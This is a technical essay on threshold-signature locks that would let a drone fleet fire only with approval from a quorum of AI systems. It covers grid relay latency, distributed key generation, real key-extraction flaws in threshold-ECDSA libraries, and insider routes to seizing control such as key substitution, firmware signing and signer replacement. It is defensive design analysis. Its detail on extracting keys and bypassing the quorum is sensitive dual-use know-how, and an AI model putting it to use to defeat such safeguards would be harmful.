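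With the Arbiter Protocol, every breaker's computer must store the relays' identities and keys and how many of them must agree. Replacing one relay means updating every breaker it can operate, and the more complicated program gives attackers more to exploit. With the Peer Protocol, the breaker checks one signature against one key. This comparison, by engineers who implemented both designs, supports the earlier case for threshold signatures in large fleets.

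### Four milliseconds

A relay must react within a quarter of a power cycle, which is 4.167 milliseconds on the 60-hertz American grid. The breaker then takes one to three more cycles, or up to 50 milliseconds, to interrupt the current. Bommareddy and colleagues measured the time from when a sensor reading was released to when the breaker changed state, with one million actions in each condition over about 24 hours. Times in the table are in milliseconds.

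| Condition of the four relays | Arbiter: average | Arbiter: slowest | Peer: average | Peer: slowest | Peer: actions over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All working | 0.79 | 1.67 | 2.05 | 2.79 | 0 |
| One unavailable | 0.84 | 2.10 | 2.13 | 3.14 | 0 |
| Two unavailable | 0.86 | 2.89 | 2.17 | 5.03 | 4 |
| One hostile | 0.89 | 2.69 | 2.27 | 3.25 | 0 |
| One hostile, one unavailable | 0.90 | 2.88 | 2.26 | 5.03 | 2 |

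The hostile relay sent corrupt partial signatures and briefly flooded the others with traffic, but this barely slowed the average action. The late actions all occurred when just two honest relays remained, because both then had to respond and a random delay in either one delayed the result. With three, the fastest two are enough.

*Real-Time Byzantine Resilient Power Grid Infrastructure* (Bommareddy, Khan and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up on different machines, again found late actions with the Peer Protocol, at rates of eight and six per million in the two hardest conditions. A version of Linux designed for predictable timing eliminated them. The slowest action then took 4.101 milliseconds, less than a tenth of a millisecond under the limit. Some runs of 100,000 actions on ordinary Linux had no late actions, so a shorter test could easily have missed the problem.

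These are good measurements of signing and checking. The relays in the first study were software stand-ins that responded to a prepared signal, so the times probably leave out most of the work a commercial relay does to recognize a fault. For the drone, the result suggests that any noticeable delay will come from the AI systems' judgement and the radio link rather than the lock.

In 2022, a team from Sandia National Laboratories tried to break the system in an exercise at PNNL. The set-up included relays from Siemens, GE and Hitachi Energy, and a fourth relay in software. According to the developers' page, *Spire*, the substation code "successfully withstood" the attack, as an earlier system for control centres had in 2017. The result is encouraging but hard to weigh, because Sandia doesn't appear to have published its own account and the developers don't say how long the attackers had, what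 access they started with or what they tried. One of the designers also holds equity, disclosed in the papers, in a company whose value the results could affect.

Bonebrake, Sebastian Cardenas and colleagues (2024) report in *ByzSec* that a later version of the design, which they developed in consultation with three relay makers, met the performance requirements for a 345-kilovolt protection scheme.

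### Assumptions that a drone would break

The substation's guarantees depend on several conditions stated by the designers. The attacker must have no physical access to the equipment and must be unable to falsify the sensor readings. The breaker must work. No more than *f* relays may be compromised at once, and every uncompromised relay must order a trip when one is needed.

A fenced substation can come close to meeting these conditions, but a drone may crash in enemy territory, where physical access is unlimited, and the faction that orders a strike may also supply the evidence for it. The assumption about sound relays is just as hard to transfer to AI systems. Relays from different makers react at slightly different moments, but because they all apply physical limits, every sound relay will trip past a certain point, whereas five sound AI systems can reach different conclusions from the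 same blurred image.

This weakens the guarantee that at least one sound signer approved. In a substation, one sound relay's order is good evidence of a real fault, but in the drone example, two compromised systems need only one honest system to make a mistake. If each honest system wrongly approves 10 per cent of bad orders, and their mistakes are independent, saboteurs who control two systems will get a third signature for about 27 per cent of those orders. With one compromised system the figure is about 5 per cent, and with none it is 0.9 per cent.

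### Permission for a shot, a mission or a week

So far, each signature has covered one release. A signature can also cover more than one, which reduces the need for contact but leaves the AI systems with less to judge.

| Permission | What the AI systems judge | How long the drone can still fire after they change their minds | When it needs contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shot | a particular target and the evidence for it | up to 5 minutes | shortly before each release |
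| One mission | a plan, an area and a maximum number of releases | the rest of the mission, perhaps 2 hours | before take-off |
| Standing, renewed weekly | whether the force should be armed at all | up to 7 days | once a week |

Of these, only permission for each shot lets the AI systems refuse a particular target. If they permit a whole mission, the lock has to count the releases itself, and someone or something else chooses the targets within the area. The signatures then don't protect a school bus that enters the area an hour after take-off.

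The best-known proposal for a standing permission is in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), where Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests a way to slow AI development in an emergency. Industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets the hardware keep running only if it receives three out of three signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of them with no military affiliation. Consumer hardware would be exempt. If the bodies stopped signing, the world could lose 90 to 99 per cent of its available computing power for a year or two, which would give people time to prepare.

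The weekly signatures would not name a device, so authorizing one machine would authorize them all. Buterin wants this because a legal order to shut down could gradually acquire exceptions for militaries and other favoured users, whereas the technical rule would leave no practical way to exempt anyone. He also argues that the ability to pause would do developers little harm until somebody used it. He calls the scheme a stopgap, since a later laptop may be able to do what a supercomputer does now. He reports no test of it.

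Some of this would suit a fleet of drones. A faction could not renew permission only for loyal units, and it would need the signers' help again every week. Requiring renewal is also more reliable than cancelling permission, because an unrenewed permission expires without any message being sent, while a jammer or a disloyal radio operator can stop a cancellation from reaching the drone.

Other parts would suit weapons badly. If all three bodies must sign, a hostile state could disarm the whole fleet by disabling or bribing one of them. A signature that applies to every drone cannot exclude one that the enemy has captured. A coup can be over in two days, so a faction that acted just after a weekly renewal might finish before it needed the next one, though daily renewal would leave it less time.

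The lock could require both a standing permission for the force, renewed each day, and a signature for each shot. The standing permission would limit the harm from a stolen batch of signed orders, and the signature for each shot would let the AI systems refuse a bad target.

### When contact is lost

The simple rule for the drone is that the lock stays shut without a valid command. If the link fails before the signature arrives, the drone keeps its munition and flies home or lands. Oktenli's proposal that a weapon abort when authorization doesn't arrive in time follows the same rule.

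It is less obvious what should happen when the link fails after the command has arrived. Suppose the lock accepts a command at 14:03 that allows a release until 14:07, and the drone loses contact at 14:04. The AI systems can no longer withdraw their approval if they see a school in the area. The lock could require a new signed confirmation every 30 seconds and cancel the permission if one doesn't arrive. This limits how out of date the approval can be, but an enemy could then disarm the drone by jamming it for half a minute.

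Jamming therefore lets an enemy block authorization whatever quorum is chosen. Armed forces will be tempted to respond with longer time windows and permission for whole missions, particularly if their opponents use drones that attack without a communications link. These changes may leave the cryptography intact but remove most of the lock's value, because a signature that is valid all day across a whole province restrains very little.

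A circuit breaker that protects a transformer has the opposite problem, because failing to act can be dangerous. If the network fails completely, no relay can gather the second approval, and the transformer may burn even though every lock works as designed. Bommareddy and colleagues deal with this mainly by making such a failure unlikely. They use spare relays and an attack-resistant local network, and rely on intrusion detection to prevent long floods of traffic.

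If any one relay could trip the breaker when the others stopped responding, an intruder who controlled one relay could cut the network and then trip the breaker alone. A better fallback might be a simple device with no network connection that trips only at a current well above the relays' normal limit. It would act later than the relays and might allow some damage, but nobody could trigger it remotely.

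Some devices have an action that is nearly always safe, and the lock can allow it without a signature. The drone should need no signature to disarm its munition, abandon an attack or land. Tripping a breaker is less clearly safe because a needless trip can cut off many customers, so the substation system requires *f* + 1 relays both to trip a breaker and to close it.

An interceptor that defends a city is harder still, because both firing and failing to fire can kill people, and there may be only seconds to collect signatures. The AI systems could sign a permission in advance that lasts an hour and covers only objects heading for the city above a certain speed. The lock would then need its own trustworthy radar to check those conditions, because otherwise it would have to rely on data from the computer requesting permission to fire.

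## Generating the key without a dealer

Before the drone's lock can check anything, someone has to create a private key, divide it among the five hosts and store the matching root public key in the lock. The simplest method is to leave this to one computer, the trusted dealer, which holds the entire key for a short time. The dealer picks the private key, encodes it in a polynomial by Shamir's method, sends each host one share and publishes the root public key.

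Connolly and colleagues describe key generation by a trusted dealer in an appendix to their FROST specification, *RFC 9591*. The dealer must generate unpredictable numbers, keep them confidential and delete them once every signer has a share, but the signers cannot verify that it has done so. The private key is only 32 bytes long, so the dealer could keep a copy almost anywhere, and the lock could not detect that the copy had been used. Even witnesses who watch a technician destroy the dealer's disk cannot know whether a copy left the machine earlier. In *ChillDKG*, a draft method for creating FROST keys for Bitcoin wallets, Ruffing and Nick therefore call the dealer a single point of failure.

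The obvious dealer for the drone is the defence ministry or one of its contractors. A faction that controlled the ministry could then keep the key and bypass the AI systems.

### The dealer in Spire

*Spire*, the power-grid software from Johns Hopkins, spreads its work over multiple computers but still begins with a dealer. In the version for control centres, several replicas (copies of the control software, usually at different sites) have to agree on a command and sign it jointly before it reaches the equipment. The installation instructions tell the operator to run a program called gen_keys, which writes the public key and every replica's key share into one directory. Each replica should then have access to its own share.

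A single program generates the threshold keys, and an intruder on the machine running it during installation could copy enough shares to sign any command. The protection against compromised replicas starts only after installation. The substation version has separate instructions and may work differently.

A dealer is a reasonable choice for research software that a single utility would install, since the utility would own all the replicas. Spire's use of RSA signatures may also have influenced the choice. An RSA private key depends on two secret primes, and generating those primes jointly on several computers is much harder than adding up polynomials. Neither reason applies to five rival developers who use FROST or BLS.

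### Five polynomials that add up to one

In distributed key generation, every signer acts as the dealer for one part of the key, and the private key is the sum of the parts. Nobody ever computes that sum. The most common protocol is Torben Pedersen's. For the three-of-five scheme, with the same arithmetic modulo 17 as before, it works as follows:

1. Each signer picks a random polynomial with a constant, a linear term and a square term. Signer 1 picks 1 + 5x + 6x².
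2. Each signer publishes a commitment to every coefficient, which is 8 raised to that coefficient, modulo 103. Signer 1 publishes 8^1, 8^5 and 8^6, or 8, 14 and 9.
3. Each signer works out the value of its polynomial at every signer's number and sends each value to that signer over an encrypted link. Signer 3 receives signer 1's value at 3, which is 70, or 2 modulo 17.
4. Each signer checks the values it receives against the published commitments, and complains if one is wrong.
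5. Each signer adds up its five values, including the one from its own polynomial. The total is its key share.

| Polynomial | Value for signer 1 | Signer 2 | Signer 3 | Signer 4 | Signer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signer 1: 1 + 5x + 6x² | 12 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 6 |
| Signer 2: 4 + 2x + x² | 7 | 12 | 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Signer 3: 9 + 8x + 7x² | 7 | 2 | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| Signer 4: 3 + 3x + 3x² | 9 | 4 | 5 | 12 | 8 |
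| Signer 5: 7 + x + x² | 9 | 13 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Sum: 7 + 2x + x² | 10 | 15 | 5 | 14 | 8 |

The bottom row contains the same five shares that the dealer handed out in the earlier example. This time, no computer has held the polynomial 7 + 2x + x². Each signer holds only its own row and column.

The check in step 4 uses a method Paul Feldman published in 1987. Signer 3 raises 8 to the value it received from signer 1 and gets 8^2 = 64. It then combines signer 1's commitments as 8 × 14^3 × 9^9, which is also 64 modulo 103. The powers 3 and 9 are signer 3's number and its square, so this product equals 8 raised to the value of signer 1's polynomial at 3. Signer 3 can therefore confirm the value without learning the polynomial. If signer 1 had sent 3 instead of 2, signer 3 would have got 8^3 = 100 and noticed the mismatch. A trusted dealer can publish commitments too, and Connolly and colleagues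 require signers to check them, but this proves only that the shares are consistent with each other, not that the dealer deleted the key.

Anyone can also compute the root public key by multiplying the five commitments to the constants. The commitments are 8, 79, 76, 100 and 72, and their product is 72, which is 8^7.

In this example, the constants of signers 1 to 4 happen to add up to 17, which counts as 0, so the private key equals signer 5's constant. Signer 5 could discover this because the other four commitments multiply to 1. Such a coincidence can easily occur with numbers this small, but it practically never happens with about 2^252 possible keys.

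The private key is unpredictable if at least one signer chooses its constant at random and keeps it secret, and the others don't adjust their choices in response. A single careful developer can therefore make up for four with poor random number generators.

Distributed key generation also removes a weak point in the enclave arrangement, where somebody had to hold each key share before releasing it to the approved program. The program can instead create its polynomial and add up its share inside the enclave, so nobody outside needs to hold it first.

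### Complaints, and agreement that the key exists

If signer 3 complains about signer 1's value, the other three cannot tell which is lying. In the classic protocol, signer 1 must publish the disputed value. If it fits the commitments, signer 3 uses it and the protocol continues. If it doesn't fit, or if signer 1 stays silent, the others exclude signer 1 and add up the remaining four polynomials. A false complaint gains signer 3 nothing, because it already knew the value.

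Publishing three values would reveal signer 1's whole polynomial, so the signers exclude any signer who receives three complaints. This is fair if at most two signers are dishonest, since at least one of the three complaints must then be genuine.

If a signer cheats or stops responding, ChillDKG stops instead of excluding that signer, and people have to find out what went wrong before they try again. The software can usually identify who was at fault, although this depends on a reliable network and sometimes on an honest coordinator. Ruffing and Nick argue that continuing without the signer would weaken the scheme from the start, turning three-of-five into two-of-four, and would let a faulty coordinator exclude any signer. They add that key generation can wait because it happens only once or every few months, whereas signing has to work every day.

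This reasoning fits the drone. One developer could delay key generation indefinitely, but no weapon would depend on the key yet.

The signers must also agree on whether the protocol succeeded. Ruffing and Nick describe a case in which someone pays money into a wallet and nobody can ever withdraw it. A fleet of drones could be locked in a similar way. Suppose signers 4 and 5 are saboteurs who send bad values only to signer 1, and signer 1's complaint never reaches the others. Signers 2 and 3 treat the protocol as successful, and the ministry stores the root public key in a thousand drones. When the saboteurs later refuse to sign, only signers 2 and 3 are left with working shares, so no drone can release its munition.

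ChillDKG prevents this by having every participant sign a record of the session. No signer accepts the new key until it has received all five signatures. The technician who stores the root public key in a lock could ask for the same signatures, which would also expose a key substituted in transit.

### A contribution that cancels the others

A signer that publishes last can try to choose a commitment that cancels everyone else's. Suppose signer 1 waits until the others have published their commitments to the constants, 79, 76, 100 and 72, whose product leaves 9 after division by 103. To make the private key 2, signer 1 needs the root public key to be 8^2, or 64. It therefore publishes 30, because 30 × 9 leaves 64 after division by 103. Signer 1 doesn't know which power of 8 gives 30, and with numbers as large as those used in practice it could never find out. But it knows the private key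 for 64, so it can sign alone.

With a quorum of three, Feldman's check would catch this. The commitment to the constant fixes one of the three points that determine the parabola, so signer 1 can prepare acceptable values for two other signers. It cannot compute the values that the remaining two should receive, so those two would complain.

Higher quorums are more vulnerable. If all five must sign, the polynomial has more terms, and signer 1 can prepare acceptable values for all four of the others. Nobody complains, and signer 1 alone controls a system that seems to need unanimous approval. With a quorum of four, signer 1 would need one accomplice who did not complain.

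The remedy is a proof of possession, in which each signer shows that it knows the constant behind its commitment. In ChillDKG, the signer uses its constant as a private key to sign its own number in the group. Signer 1 could not produce this signature for 30. Because each signer signs its own number rather than some fixed text, it cannot copy another signer's commitment and proof.

### Influencing which key comes out

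Even with proof of possession, a signer that publishes last can influence the public key. It can try many constants and keep the one that produces the key it prefers, and because it knows that constant, it can still pass the proof. The signers can prevent this by first exchanging hashes of their commitments and revealing the commitments only after all the hashes have arrived.

However, Gennaro, Jarecki, Krawczyk and Rabin (2007) showed in *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* that an attacker who controls a few signers can use the complaints in Pedersen's protocol to bias the key. For example, signer 1 can send signer 3 a wrong value and wait for the complaint. By then, all the commitments are public, so signer 1 can compute that the root public key will be 72 with its contribution and 9 without it. It can then publish the correct value and stay in if it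 prefers 72, or say nothing and be excluded if it prefers 9. A signer that wanted an odd public key would have two chances instead of one, so it would succeed about three times in four rather than half the time.

This bias does not reveal the private key, which still includes the honest signers' random constants. Gennaro and colleagues also prove that Pedersen's protocol is good enough for threshold Schnorr signatures, which include FROST. Ruffing and Nick cite a later proof that covers FROST used with the simplified protocol at the core of ChillDKG.

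The bias is dangerous when a system uses the public key for something besides checking signatures. A Bitcoin public key, for example, can conceal a second set of spending rules. Ruffing and Nick explain that, with the standard protocol, a malicious participant could hide a rule in the joint key and use it to spend the money without the other signers. ChillDKG adjusts the key to prevent this. The drone's lock only checks signatures against the root public key, so an attacker would gain little by biasing that key.

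Gennaro and colleagues also designed a protocol that removes the bias. The signers first publish commitments that conceal even the public key, and then settle all complaints. They reveal the ordinary commitments only after the list of contributors is final. If a signer then refuses to reveal its own, the others reconstruct its contribution from the values they hold, so dropping out no longer changes the key. The protocol requires more communication than Pedersen's.

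Katz writes in *Round-Optimal Fully Secure Distributed Key Generation* that most recent protocols either let one corrupt party bias the key or let one party prevent the group from generating it. He proves that no one-round protocol can avoid bias. *Adaptively Secure, Universally Composable Distributed Generation of Discrete-Logarithm Based Keys* presents a protocol that always produces a key in three rounds if most parties are honest. For the drone, a protocol that may stop without producing a key seems good enough, because the ministry can investigate and start again.

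### Software that gave one signer the whole key

A sound protocol can still fail if the software leaves out a check. The best-known failures affected threshold versions of ECDSA, which a lock designer might choose because common hardware supports it. ECDSA divides by the one-time value, so the signers must multiply secrets held on different computers rather than just add partial answers. Two widely used protocols, GG18 and GG20, do this with a form of encryption for which each signer generates its own parameters. Malformed parameters can make the other signers' messages leak their secrets, so each signer must prove that its parameters are well formed.

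Fireblocks' *BitForge* (2023) reported that the published description of GG18 and GG20 omitted one of the necessary proofs, so programmers who followed it reproduced the mistake. An attacker who controlled one party could extract the whole private key, after 16 signatures in some implementations and up to a billion in others. A related flaw in software for Lindell17, a two-party protocol, arose because programmers departed from the original paper and mishandled failed signatures. Together, the flaws affected more than 15 wallet providers, blockchains and open-source projects. Fireblocks sells a competing product, but it demonstrated the attacks on working open-source code.

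Verichains, a security company, disclosed a set of attacks called TSSHOCK in the same month, August 2023. Here the software did require a proof but checked it badly. Some libraries encoded the data ambiguously, and others had shortened the proof to save time, in one case from 128 repetitions to one. On several popular libraries, one malicious party could extract the full key after one or two signatures without causing an error that the others would notice. If a drone used such software, a single developer could have the full key after the second properly approved strike and could then approve further strikes alone.

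Auditors at Kudelski Security had found part of the problem in 2019, when they reported the ambiguous encoding in Binance's tss-lib, one of the most popular libraries. They rated it as low severity, and the first fix was inadequate.

Of the nine projects that Verichains listed in 2023, five had fixed the TSSHOCK flaws: BNB Chain (the current home of tss-lib), Multichain, Taurus, THORChain and Threshold Network. Axelar and ING Bank had not, although Axelar said its network didn't use the affected code. ZenGo X did not intend to fix a library that it no longer maintained. Verichains lists the ninth, Swingby, as both "fixed" and "not yet fixed". Threshold Network's *BitForge and TSShock* says the network's Bitcoin service was protected against both sets of flaws from June 2023, before either became public.

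Fireblocks credits Coinbase and Zengo with fixing the BitForge flaws promptly. Blockworks' *Crypto wallets patch zero-day vulnerabilities to safeguard user funds* lists Binance among the companies that had patched their software, but HKCERT's *New BitForge cryptocurrency wallet flaws lets hackers steal crypto* reports that Binance was still vulnerable when Fireblocks published. All these statements date from around the time of the disclosures, so they are a poor guide to what a buyer would find today.

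Repairing the software isn't enough if someone has already extracted the key. Verichains advises wallet owners to generate new keys and move their money. A fleet owner would have to replace the root public key in every lock.

FROST and BLS don't use the encryption parameters that caused these problems, but they depend on Shamir's method, which programmers have also implemented incorrectly. Trail of Bits' *Disclosing Shamir’s Secret Sharing vulnerabilities and announcing ZKDocs* (2021) describes two bugs in tss-lib and most of its active forks. A participant who registered under a maliciously chosen number could steal other participants' secret keys or crash their computers.

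A signer's number matters because a polynomial's value at 0 is its secret constant. In the toy example, which works modulo 17, the number 17 is the same as 0. If signer 5 registered as number 17, the others would send it their secret constants, 1, 4, 9 and 3, and it could add its own 7 to get the private key. The values would all pass Feldman's check because they would be correct. The software has to reject any signer number equal to 0 under the modulus before it computes anything.

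Trail of Bits lists six affected code repositories. Four came from Binance, Swingby, THORChain and ZenGo X, whose software also appears on Verichains' list from two years later. A fifth came from Keep Network, which merged into Threshold Network, which is also on that list. Five developers who distrust each other could still install the same library and share its bugs. It would be safer if at least three of them wrote their own software to a common specification and tested that the programs worked together.

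Specifications for key generation are less mature than those for signing. Connolly and colleagues specify only the dealer method, *BIP445* (siv2r, 2026), a proposal for FROST signing on Bitcoin, leaves key generation out, and ChillDKG is a draft. In NIST's call for threshold schemes, Brandão and Peralta give key generation its own category and require the results to be interchangeable with ordinary keys, so the same lock would work however the signers made their key. *Security of threshold schemes in the Threshold Call* (Brandão, 2025) explains that teams must prove that the key stays secret even if some parties cheat. The proof may rely on a trusted set-up if the teams identify it clearly, so a buyer should check whether a scheme's set-up reintroduces a dealer.

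### New shares for the same key

An intruder who steals one share this year and two more next year can sign alone, unless the shares change in between. The signers can refresh them without a dealer by repeating the key generation with every polynomial's constant term set to zero. If the five new polynomials add up to 4x + 2x², signer number i adds 4i + 2i² to its old share.

| Signer | Old share | Amount added | New share |
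|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| 2 | 15 | 16 | 14 |
| 3 | 5 | 13 | 1 |
| 4 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The new shares lie on 7 + 6x + 3x², so the private key is still 7 and the lock needs no update. With the usual weights, signers 1, 3 and 5 get 4 × 16 + 3 × 1 + 11 × 10 = 177, which is 7 modulo 17. A thief who combined signer 1's old share with the new shares of signers 3 and 5 would get 153, which is 0 modulo 17, not 7. The signers can use the commitments to check that nobody has changed the key, because the commitment to a constant of zero is always 8^0, or 1.

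Refreshing helps only if the intruder has lost access to the host, since an intruder who is still there gets the new share too. It works best when the hosts are also regularly restarted from clean software, like those in the substation. The hosts must also delete their old shares, including any in backups. NIST encourages teams to discuss such recovery methods but doesn't require them to provide one.

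### Adding and removing signers

A similar procedure can change the number of signers or the quorum. Suppose the ministry wants to move from three of five to four of seven. Signers 1, 3 and 5 multiply their original shares by their weights and get 6, 15 and 3, which add up to 24, or 7 modulo 17. Each then chooses a random cubic polynomial with its result as the constant term and sends one value of the polynomial to each of the seven new signers. Each new signer adds the three values it receives to get a share of the same private key. Any four of the new signers can then sign.

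Everyone can check that the old signers used the right numbers. Signer 1's public share key is 8^10, or 93, and its weight is 4, so the commitment to its new constant must be 93^4, or 9.

The old signers should keep their shares until all seven new ones have confirmed that theirs work. If they deleted them sooner, a cheater who had sent some bad values could leave the new group unable to sign. Ruffing and Nick mention that researchers found an attack much like the one that locks up a wallet in one implementation of this procedure.

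Old shares remain a security risk after resharing, because a developer that leaves the group can keep its share. If the ministry replaces three of the five developers over ten years, the three former suppliers may still hold three shares from the first year, enough to fire every drone that has the original root public key. Raising the quorum to four doesn't help, because three of the old shares are still enough. To shut out the former suppliers for certain, the ministry would have to generate a new key and install it in every lock, which resharing was supposed to avoid.

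## Who controls the system after the key exists

Suppose the five developers generate the drones' signing key correctly and all sign a record of the session. A technician then has to load the root public key into a thousand drones. The night before, the technician makes an ordinary key pair on a laptop, then loads that public key into the locks instead. Every lock works as designed, except that it now obeys commands the technician signs alone.

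This substitution would soon be discovered, because the drones would reject the first genuine command. A more careful technician could hide it with a relay in the radio link that checks each genuine command and re-signs it with the substitute key. Exercises would then succeed and approval from three of the five AI systems would still seem necessary, but one person with the substitute key could fire the whole fleet.

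Any one of six jobs could give the person doing it this kind of control without their having to break any cryptography. Two of these jobs are installing the key and signing the lock's firmware, the program stored inside it.

| Job | What its holder could do | Who might notice | Remedy | What the remedy leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installing the root public key | make drones obey a different key | anyone who reads the key out of a lock | witnessed installation in write-once memory | a wrong key is permanent too |
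| Signing the lock's firmware | remove the signature check | anyone who can compare the firmware with its source code | a quorum for every update | flaws in firmware that the quorum approved |
| Changing the list of signers | appoint obedient approvers | the remaining signers | existing signers approve each change | slow replacement by lawful means |
| Keeping backup keys | sign without the AI systems | possibly nobody | each developer backs up only its own share | more places from which to steal a share |
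| Supplying chips or random numbers to every signer | work out several key shares | outside researchers, perhaps years later | different suppliers | the same component under different brands |
| Hosting several shares in one cloud account | use all of them | the provider, if it examines its logs | no more than two shares per account | one government's power over every provider |

### Putting the right key in the lock

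A lock can report which root public key it holds, and an inspector can compare that key with the record the developers signed. This check exposes the technician's simple substitution, but it fails if someone has also altered the firmware, because the lock can then report the right key and still accept commands authorized by a second one. A genuine test command wouldn't reveal the alteration, since the lock would accept that too. The inspector would have to guess the second key to find it by testing.

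Write-once memory stores the key in fuses that a programmer can burn but not restore. Nobody can overwrite the key later, but this also makes the first installer's choice final. If thieves obtain three key shares, the ministry has to replace a chip in every drone.

The internet's Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into computers' numerical addresses, has a similar problem. Servers called resolvers look up these names, and many check the answers through a chain of signatures that begins with one root public key stored in the resolver. ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates DNS, changed the root key on 11 October 2026, for only the second time. Four days later it announced that the change had gone as planned but had affected some systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS.

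Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* cites one user's report of a router whose firmware contained only the old key, so name lookups failed whenever signature checking was on. Other devices keep old keys too long. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) reports that about 3.5 per cent of the resolvers that announce their keys still hold the original one from 2010, which ICANN revoked in 2019. A drone with the router's fault would be useless after a key change, while one that kept the old key would still accept commands from anyone who had stolen it.

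DNS resolvers can replace the key automatically. They look for a new root key that the old one has signed, and trust it only after seeing it for 30 days. As Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) points out, a forger would have to keep control of the infrastructure for over a month before resolvers accepted a false key. A drone's lock could work in a similar way:

1. It receives a new root public key with a signature from the current quorum.
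2. It starts a 30-day timer and reports the waiting key to anyone who asks.
3. It drops the new key if any two developers send a signed objection.
4. If nobody objects in time, it adopts the new key and permanently disables the old one.

If the lock waited a month before accepting a new key, honest developers would have a chance to stop a change that three compromised hosts had signed. But someone has to notice the change, and an objection may not reach a drone that spends the month in a crate. The delay also means that a stolen key stays valid for another month. The lock could suspend the stolen key at once, but then the drone would be unusable for that month.

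Even honest operators can struggle to establish which devices have which key. ICANN and Verisign, the company that helps it run the DNS root, postponed the first change of the root's key from 2017 to 2018 because the reports from resolvers were contradictory. A ministry that owns all its drones should have a better inventory, but that inventory is poor evidence when the ministry itself is under suspicion.

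### What witnesses and inspectors can see

ICANN generates and uses the private half of the DNS root key at formal ceremonies. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) explains that the key stays inside hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect interference. Activating the key requires three of seven crypto officers, who come from outside ICANN, according to BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*. This differs from threshold signing because the whole key exists inside the module and the quorum controls only its activation.

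The ceremonies also divide the work around the key. The *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) from IANA, the ICANN function that operates the key, lists separate roles for the administrator who runs the ceremony, the controllers of the safes, and internal and external witnesses. IANA (2026) also reports a sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key without exceptions. These audits are good evidence that people followed the procedure, but weaker evidence about what happens inside the modules, which neither witnesses nor auditors can observe.

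Witnesses also depend on whoever prepares the material. In the DNS ceremonies, the officers help sign a file of public keys that Verisign generates a month or two beforehand, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). If the file were wrong and nobody compared it with an independent copy, even a flawless ceremony would produce a valid signature on the wrong keys.

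For the drones, each of the five developers could send a witness with its own copy of the root public key, along with witnesses from a court and from an opposition party in the legislature. The witnesses would watch the technician connect to each lock, then compare the stored key with their copies. At ten minutes per drone, checking a fleet of a thousand would take 167 hours, or about four working weeks, which is slow but feasible. Rival institutions are better witnesses than several offices of one ministry because a faction would find it harder to recruit them all or order them all to ignore a mismatch.

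An emergency could keep witnesses away. Wessels and Arends recount that remote attendance replaced in-person DNS ceremonies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Nothing suggests that anyone abused this change, and it kept an essential service running. But a faction planning a coup could declare its own emergency, so the rules for installing keys should state in advance that the old key stays in place if there are no witnesses.

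After the witnesses leave, inspectors can check drones at random for later changes. Suppose they choose 50 of 1,000 drones and always detect a wrong key or altered firmware in the drones they inspect. If 100 drones have been altered, the inspectors have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. With 50 altered drones the chance is about 93 per cent, but with ten it is only 40 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten, they would need to inspect about 260 drones. Inspection is therefore much better at preventing the capture of a whole fleet than at preventing an assassination, for which a single drone may be enough. The inspectors must also choose the drones themselves and keep their choice secret, because a faction that learns it in advance can repair those drones before the inspection.

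### Firmware, and who may change it

A drone's lock may require three of five AI systems to approve a strike, but if the lock's manufacturer alone can sign new firmware, the manufacturer controls the drone, because it can issue a version that treats every signature as valid. Firmware updates usually need the manufacturer's signature, which stops strangers from installing their own version but gives no protection from the manufacturer.

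Requiring the same three-of-five quorum for firmware closes this gap but creates another. An intruder who briefly controls three hosts could install firmware that abolishes the quorum for good, which is worse than ordering one strike. Firmware should therefore have a separate key, whose shares the developers keep offline and use only when their staff meet. This key can also have a higher quorum, such as four of five, since updates are seldom as urgent as strikes. Any two developers could then block an update, which is usually harmless because the drone keeps its existing firmware, but is harmful when the update repairs a serious flaw.

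The developers need to know what they are signing. Each could compile the lock's source code on its own computers and sign only if the result has the same hash as the manufacturer's file. This catches code added in the factory, but all five developers could still overlook a subtle mistake in the source. The lock must also refuse older versions, or an attacker could reinstall a properly signed one with a known flaw.

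Firmware that nobody can change avoids the question of who may update it. This is more practical for a lock than for most computers, because the lock has only a few checks to perform. But if one of those checks turns out to be flawed, the only fix is to replace the hardware.

Under proposals called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, each AI chip would have a tamper-resistant processor that checks whether the owner's use of the chip follows certain rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs. In the international version, changing the rules would require signatures from a quorum of countries, so neither the chip's owner nor the country that made it could rewrite them alone. Buterin's weekly signatures would decide whether hardware may keep running, whereas this quorum would also decide what it may do.

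The countries in such a quorum would be rivals with strong reasons to examine one another's proposals, whereas the drone's five developers all sell to the same ministry and have a commercial reason to sign what it requests. A mixed firmware quorum, with perhaps three developers, a court and an allied government, would be harder for the ministry to influence. It would also be slower, and rivals who can block changes may leave a known flaw unrepaired. The chip proposals also face that problem, and no deployed system yet shows how often it would arise.

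### Choosing the signers

The locks cannot detect a change of signers behind a threshold signature, so a ministry could replace one developer a year with a more compliant one and control a quorum of three after three years. Each contract might look reasonable by itself, and the Anthropic ruling suggests a court might uphold the removals.

Removing developers without replacing them makes a strike easier to block. If one of the five leaves and the quorum stays at three, the remaining four can still authorize a strike, but any two of them can block it, whereas blocking previously took three. The ministry could then justify appointing a replacement quickly on operational grounds.

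DNS key holders are replaced in public. The agenda for a February 2025 ceremony included replacing two of the crypto officers for the California site. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 56* (2025) provides an archive of the live broadcast and separate audit footage. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* names the current and former holders, their countries and their years of service. Anyone who followed the list could see a gradual takeover of these posts.

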